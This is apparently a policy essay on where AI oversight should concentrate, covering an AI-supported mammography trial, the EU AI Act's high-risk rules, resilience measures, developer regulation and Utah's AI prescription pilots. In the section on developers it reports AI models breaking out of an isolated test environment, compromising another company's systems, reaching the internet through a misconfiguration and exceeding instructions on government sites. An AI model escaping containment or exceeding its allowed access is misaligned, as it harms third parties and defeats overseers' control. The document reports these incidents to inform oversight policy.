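Screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to that standard or to screening with AI. The AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read each low-risk scan and two read each high-risk scan (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026). About 90% of scans in the AI group went to a single reader, which cut the reading workload by 44%.

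| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |
| Cancers diagnosed in the two years after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening without raising more false alarms. Over the next two years, only 11 fewer cancers came to light, a difference that could be due to chance. If all the extra cancers would have caused symptoms within those two years, the drop should have been much closer to 76. Some would probably have caused symptoms later, and screening is meant to find those early, but others might never have harmed the women. Later rounds of screening should help to separate these possibilities.

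Even so, the trial is much stronger evidence than the experiments with planted errors, because it followed real patients, real radiologists and a real product. It was designed to show that screening with AI wasn't appreciably worse, and it did so while nearly halving the work. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Results from routine screening in Germany point the same way. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that among 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled women for further tests at about the same rate. The German women were not randomly assigned, so some of the difference in cancers found may have other causes.

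### What separates the good cases from the bad

Mammogram readers did badly with AI in Dratsch's experiment and well in Sweden, so the task doesn't explain the results. How closely the AI fit the old routine doesn't explain them either. The Swedish programme went from two readers to one for most scans and got better results. Hospitals that installed the first sepsis tool kept their doctors and their checks, and got many false warnings.

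| | Robodebt | First sepsis tool | Swedish screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone test it on the people concerned before relying on it? | Pilots ran, but nobody evaluated them properly | Many hospitals did not | Yes, in a randomised trial with early safety results |
| Could the person checking see the evidence? | Usually no official checked | Yes, at the bedside | Yes, on the scan |
| What happened to the checker's workload? | It passed to the people accused | False warnings added to it | It fell, and high-risk scans kept two readers |
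| How did errors come to light? | Complaints, then the courts | Outside researchers compared warnings with records | Researchers followed every woman for two years |

The Swedish arrangement had an accurate tool and used it to decide where people should look hardest, so the time saved on low-risk scans didn't come at the expense of high-risk ones. Officers approving AI-recommended strikes have no such protection if commanders simply send them more targets. Seeing the evidence wasn't enough either, since Dratsch's radiologists could see every mammogram and still followed wrong AI suggestions. It probably helps more if people form a view before they see the AI's verdict, or never see one.

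Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, and the organisations had different aims. Swedish screening exists to find cancer, so a missed cancer counts as a failure and somebody records it. The Australian government wanted savings, and every wrong debt that a frightened person paid counted towards them. Errors that favour the organisation are therefore especially likely to go uncorrected. If the insurer's AI letters gave customers an appeal deadline that was too early, the company would receive fewer appeals, and its managers could easily conclude that customers were happier with their settlements.

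## Where oversight should concentrate

Organisations rarely look for errors that save them money, so outsiders have to look for some of them. Regulators, auditors and independent evaluators can examine only a small share of what AI does. They could choose that share by what is at stake in each use, by how well the people and systems exposed to a failure could cope with it, by which company built the model and what the model can do, or by whether a use changes who decides. Governments have already written rules of each kind, and the invented insurer would fare very differently under each.

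### By the stakes of each use

An overseer who sets priorities by stakes looks hardest where a single mistake does the most damage. Wrongly refusing a disability benefit can cause someone to lose their home, while double-booking a meeting room wastes ten minutes. Setting priorities this way doesn't require forecasting how fast AI will spread or how much work it will rearrange.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies this idea to companies and public bodies. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body already has to assess, such as many medical devices. It can also have a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, marking exams, assessing loan applications or deciding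 on welfare benefits. Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and let people oversee the system.

Even in the EU, these rules would not cover the invented insurer. Annex III includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not claims for a flooded kitchen, so neither the letters nor the AI settlements count as high-risk. Yet a family that wrongly loses a £4,000 payment may suffer as much as one whose bank wrongly refuses a loan. Any list will have such gaps, though the Commission reviews this one every year and can add to it. The Act also covers only software that infers how to produce its output, so it would probably not cover a fixed averaging formula like Robodebt's, even though reclaiming benefits is on the list.

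EU lawmakers have since postponed the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, and those for products to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. A system already on the market when the rules start must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If uses that fit existing routines spread first, many will arrive during the sixteen extra months and may never face the rules. Suppliers update AI products often, so some will lose this exemption.

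The same regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience. These are the usual reasons for buying AI that fits an existing routine.

The White House's budget office issued a comparable rule for federal agencies in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, according to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. Agencies have to test such systems before use, assess their impact, watch for harm and train staff. They may grant waivers but have to report and publish them, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

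Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. Some had met the requirements, some had reclassified their uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a use can be honest, but the agency itself judges how much weight its staff give to an AI's output, and it saves a lot of work if it judges that weight to be low.

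### What Article 6(3) exempts

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a system listed in Annex III if it poses no significant risk of harm. Without this exemption, the list would cover a lot of harmless software used in recruitment or welfare. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or prepares for an assessment.

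Here is how an invented benefits office might fare.

| What the AI does | Condition it might meet | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts incoming forms by type | Narrow procedural task | Exempt |
| Improves the wording of a letter an officer has written | Improves finished work | Exempt |
| Flags rulings that depart from the office's usual pattern, for a supervisor to examine | Detects patterns | Exempt |
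| Translates a claimant's medical letter for the officer | Preparatory task | Exempt |
| Scores each claimant's likelihood of fraud | None, because it profiles people | High-risk |
| Recommends approval or refusal, for an officer to sign | None | High-risk |

The fraud score doesn't qualify for the exemption because systems that profile people always count as high-risk, as ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* explains. The recommendation doesn't qualify either, even though an officer signs it. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reads the Commission's draft as meaning that human involvement doesn't by itself take a listed use out of the high-risk class. Under the draft, a supplier also can't get the exemption by dividing a benefits agent into five small steps and calling each one narrow if the steps together materially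 influence a decision about a person.

Nearly all the uses exempt under Article 6(3) fit existing routines, and those are the uses that should get the most oversight if the oversight claim is right. The exemption seems reasonable for sorting forms. It is harder to justify for the translation, because one mistranslated sentence about a claimant's illness could decide the case, and an officer who can't read the original can't catch the error.

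The supplier first classifies its own system, and national authorities supervise. A supplier that relies on the exemption has to record its reasons, and the original Act also required it to register the system in an EU database. In its proposal for the 2026 amendments, the Commission sought to lighten that registration duty, according to IPEX, the EU parliaments' information exchange. A database of exempted systems is one of the few ways outsiders can notice a wrong exemption.

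Under the draft guidelines, a supplier that markets a general chatbot for almost any purpose can't avoid the high-risk class just by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of service. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants may take on a supplier's duties. None of this is settled, since the guidelines aren't binding and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, as EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports.

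### By how well people could cope with a failure

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can predict which AI risks will matter well enough to base policy on forecasts. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, which means limiting how far damage spreads and helping society recover. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

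Resilience is useful under many different forecasts. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers is safer whether AI, a hacker or a burst pipe disables them, and whether that happens in 2027 or 2047. Defences close to the harm can also use information that a developer lacks. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but the recipient's mail system can check who sent the message and where its links lead.

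Financial regulators took this approach after May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Automated trading seems to have played a part. Regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast, and these work even if nobody knows which program is at fault. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires banks and insurers to test their systems, report serious incidents and plan how they would leave an important technology supplier.

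The invented insurer could build its own circuit breaker. Suppose its AI normally pays out £400,000 a day and stops if the day's total reaches £600,000. If a fault doubles every payment, the AI stops three quarters of the way through the first day, after £300,000 of overpayments. Without the limit, a fault that went unnoticed until the monthly audit, 20 working days later, would cost £8 million. But if the fault made every payment 25% too small, the limit would never trigger and customers would bear the loss. The insurer would need a second limit for unusually low payments, which it has less reason to install.

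OpenAI also supports resilience. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to make developers, hosting services, businesses and users secure the systems they control, and describes a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument, that no single company can secure agents that move across the internet. OpenAI's proposal would strengthen defences, but it would also spread the cost of guarding against AI companies' products over everyone those products might reach.

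Resilience is little help in deciding where overseers should start, because almost anything could be made more resilient. It also depends on people having time to recover and something left to recover. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect automated research to speed up AI within a few years, so they have reason to doubt that people will have that time.

### By developer and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and much less when companies develop it. Events at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that this view needs qualification.

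During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of the environment meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. In September, an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

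Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the halt hours after disclosing other incidents from the summer, in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they found developers' access keys for government data, though they collected only public information.

No insurer or hospital had adopted the research model, so an overseer who waited to see how customers used it would have acted too late. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an agent with tools inside OpenAI is already in use, and that the September incident did no known damage. The incident is good evidence that a hazard can exist before any diffusion, but it doesn't show how large that hazard is. The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence because it harmed another company.

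Overseeing developers is also practical, because a handful of companies build the most capable models, and evaluators who find a fault at one of them can keep it from reaching thousands of customers. But testing inside the company may miss what ordinary use reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a small internal trial of a model for long tasks exposed kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

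Two American states and the EU now address developers directly.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to start in January 2027 | Published in July 2025; voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Who it covers | Developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Large developers of frontier models | For its safety chapter, developers of the most capable general models, normally above 10²⁵ operations |
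| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53 goes furthest on internal use. It requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only inside the company. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI complies with the Californian and European rules using a threshold of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

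California might not have required the developer to report the September incident. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that briefly gets onto the internet and hurts nobody may meet neither condition. The EU's rules mostly apply once a company puts a model on the market, so they may not cover a model that stays inside the company.

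Rules tied to computing power also become outdated quickly. If the efficiency of AI software keeps growing threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years by one that needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵, far below California's threshold and only just above Europe's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* avoids this problem by basing its safeguards on what a model can do. Models at its "Critical" level require safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release them. But OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

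Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a model's abilities outran its means of control, but dropped the commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if the others carried on. President Trump has shown no wish to make all developers pause. Condon quotes him as saying that America would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China.

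OpenAI has meanwhile tightened its procedures. Under the rules it announced in August, monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff have to pause the training run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false (Fortune, 2026). A model could therefore act for up to an hour after the software detected a problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes further protections, including isolated environments during research and close monitoring once staff use the models.

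OpenAI has also asked for stricter requirements. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its safeguards from inside the company. Such access can uncover real problems, as when METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in October. But OpenAI could still end the arrangement unless the law guaranteed a right of inspection.

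Even perfect oversight of developers would not fix the wrong appeal deadline in the insurer's letters. The supplier may never see the insurer's template, and no single letter would cause anywhere near $1 billion in damage.

### By a change in who decides

Overseers can also watch for when a decision passes from a person to a machine. Two pilots in Utah, where a state office can relax rules for companies testing AI, show this shift. In early 2026 the state allowed Doctronic's AI system to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. In October it let Nolla Health's AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

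In the acne pilot, a new prescription depends on a diagnosis that the AI now makes, and Utah loosens the supervision of these prescriptions in stages. A renewal continues a decision that a doctor has already made. The acne pilot still looks safer judged by stakes, because its AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, while a wrong renewal of a medicine for a chronic condition could do serious harm.

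| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

This arrangement puts the most scrutiny where the old check has just disappeared, and it gives the company and the state a record of performance before they relax oversight. The rarer an error is, the less likely it is to appear in that record. If the AI makes a certain mistake with probability p for each patient, the chance that it makes no such mistake in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ.

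| How often the mistake occurs | Chance of seeing none in 100 patients | Chance of seeing none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 patient in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |

Five hundred reviews will almost certainly expose a common mistake but will probably miss one that affects 1 in 1,000 patients. This assumes that the physician notices every mistake, which automation bias makes unlikely. A rare mistake may not matter much for acne creams, but the same stages would be too short for drugs that can kill. The length of each stage should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

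Since 2018, European privacy law has given people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a machine makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it, so companies can't necessarily avoid the rule by having a person sign. The American directive on autonomous weapons also distinguishes weapons by whether a person selected the target, but it gives little guidance on how carefully the person must do so.

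Rules of this kind work badly when a decision shifts slowly. The insurer's adjuster, who approves two hundred figures a day, stops deciding them without anyone choosing a date for the change. A regulator could instead use workload as a trigger, for example by requiring a new review whenever the number of decisions per reviewer more than doubles after an organisation installs AI. The insurer already counts its decisions and reviewers, so the rule would be easy to follow. It would still not trigger a review of the letters, because the same clerk goes on reading every one.

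### A worked comparison

Suppose a country can afford to strengthen oversight of only one of three problems. All the figures are invented.

| Problem | Calculation | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine uses, such as letters | 50 million uses × 0.1% undetected errors × $200 | $10 million |
| High-stakes decisions, such as medical ones | 2,000 uses × 1% undetected errors × $100,000 | $2 million |
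| A disaster that a frontier model causes | 1-in-1,000 chance × $50 billion | $50 million |

The expected loss is $1,000 for a single high-stakes decision and 20 cents for a letter, so an expert could sensibly spend an hour on each decision but not on each letter. In total, though, the letters do five times as much harm as the decisions, and the possible disaster outweighs both. Small changes in the assumptions would change this ranking.

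| Changed assumption | Routine uses | High-stakes decisions | Disaster | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $2m | $50m | Checking developers |
| People reading the letters catch 50% of mistakes instead of 90% | $50m | $2m | $50m | Watching what happens to the people who decide and check |
| High-stakes uses grow to 100,000 a year | $10m | $100m | $50m | Going by stakes |
| The chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 | $10m | $2m | $5m | Checking routine uses |

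The second row assumes that 1% of drafts contain a mistake. The third row depends on the lag claim. If transformative uses stay rare for decades, high-stakes decisions remain a small part of the total loss. They account for more of it than the letters once there are 10,000 such decisions a year, five times the starting number. Nobody can measure the chance of disaster well enough to tell one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, yet choosing one figure over the other changes which problem comes first.

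Resilience does well if it reduces every kind of loss. If refunds, backups and quick repairs recovered a fifth of all three losses, the country would save $12.4 million of the $62 million total, more than it would save by removing every error from the letters. But $10 million of that saving would come from the disaster, and it is doubtful that anyone could recover a fifth of a $50 billion loss.

An overseer also can't tell from the size of a loss how much of it can be prevented. Suppose the country has $1 million to spend. Experts could review all 2,000 high-stakes decisions at $500 each, and if they caught half the errors, they would save $1 million. Testing the model behind the letters with the same money might remove 30% of its errors and save $3 million. Outside evaluation of frontier developers would save $5 million if it lowered the chance of disaster by a tenth, but the country couldn't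 know whether it had.

Shared models also link errors that would otherwise be independent. If each letter goes wrong separately, the country can expect about 50,000 errors every year, give or take a few hundred. But if most organisations use one model, a faulty update could spoil a tenth of all letters for a year, causing 5 million errors and costing $1 billion. If that happens in one year out of a hundred, the average cost is still $10 million a year. A regulator would see nothing wrong in the other ninety-nine years, but in the bad year complaints offices and courts would be overwhelmed. The letters would then resemble the disaster more than a routine nuisance, and testing the update before release would do more good than training clerks.

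Linked errors are also easier to find. If a tenth of letters are wrong, a reader who picks 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one wrong letter. If only one letter in a thousand is wrong, the reader needs a sample of about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A regulator who read 50 letters a week could expect to catch the faulty update within about a week, which would limit the loss to roughly $19 million instead of $1 billion. This works for a wrong appeal deadline, which a reader who knows the rules can spot in the letter. To notice that a letter had left out one of the adjuster's reasons, the reader would also need the adjuster's notes.
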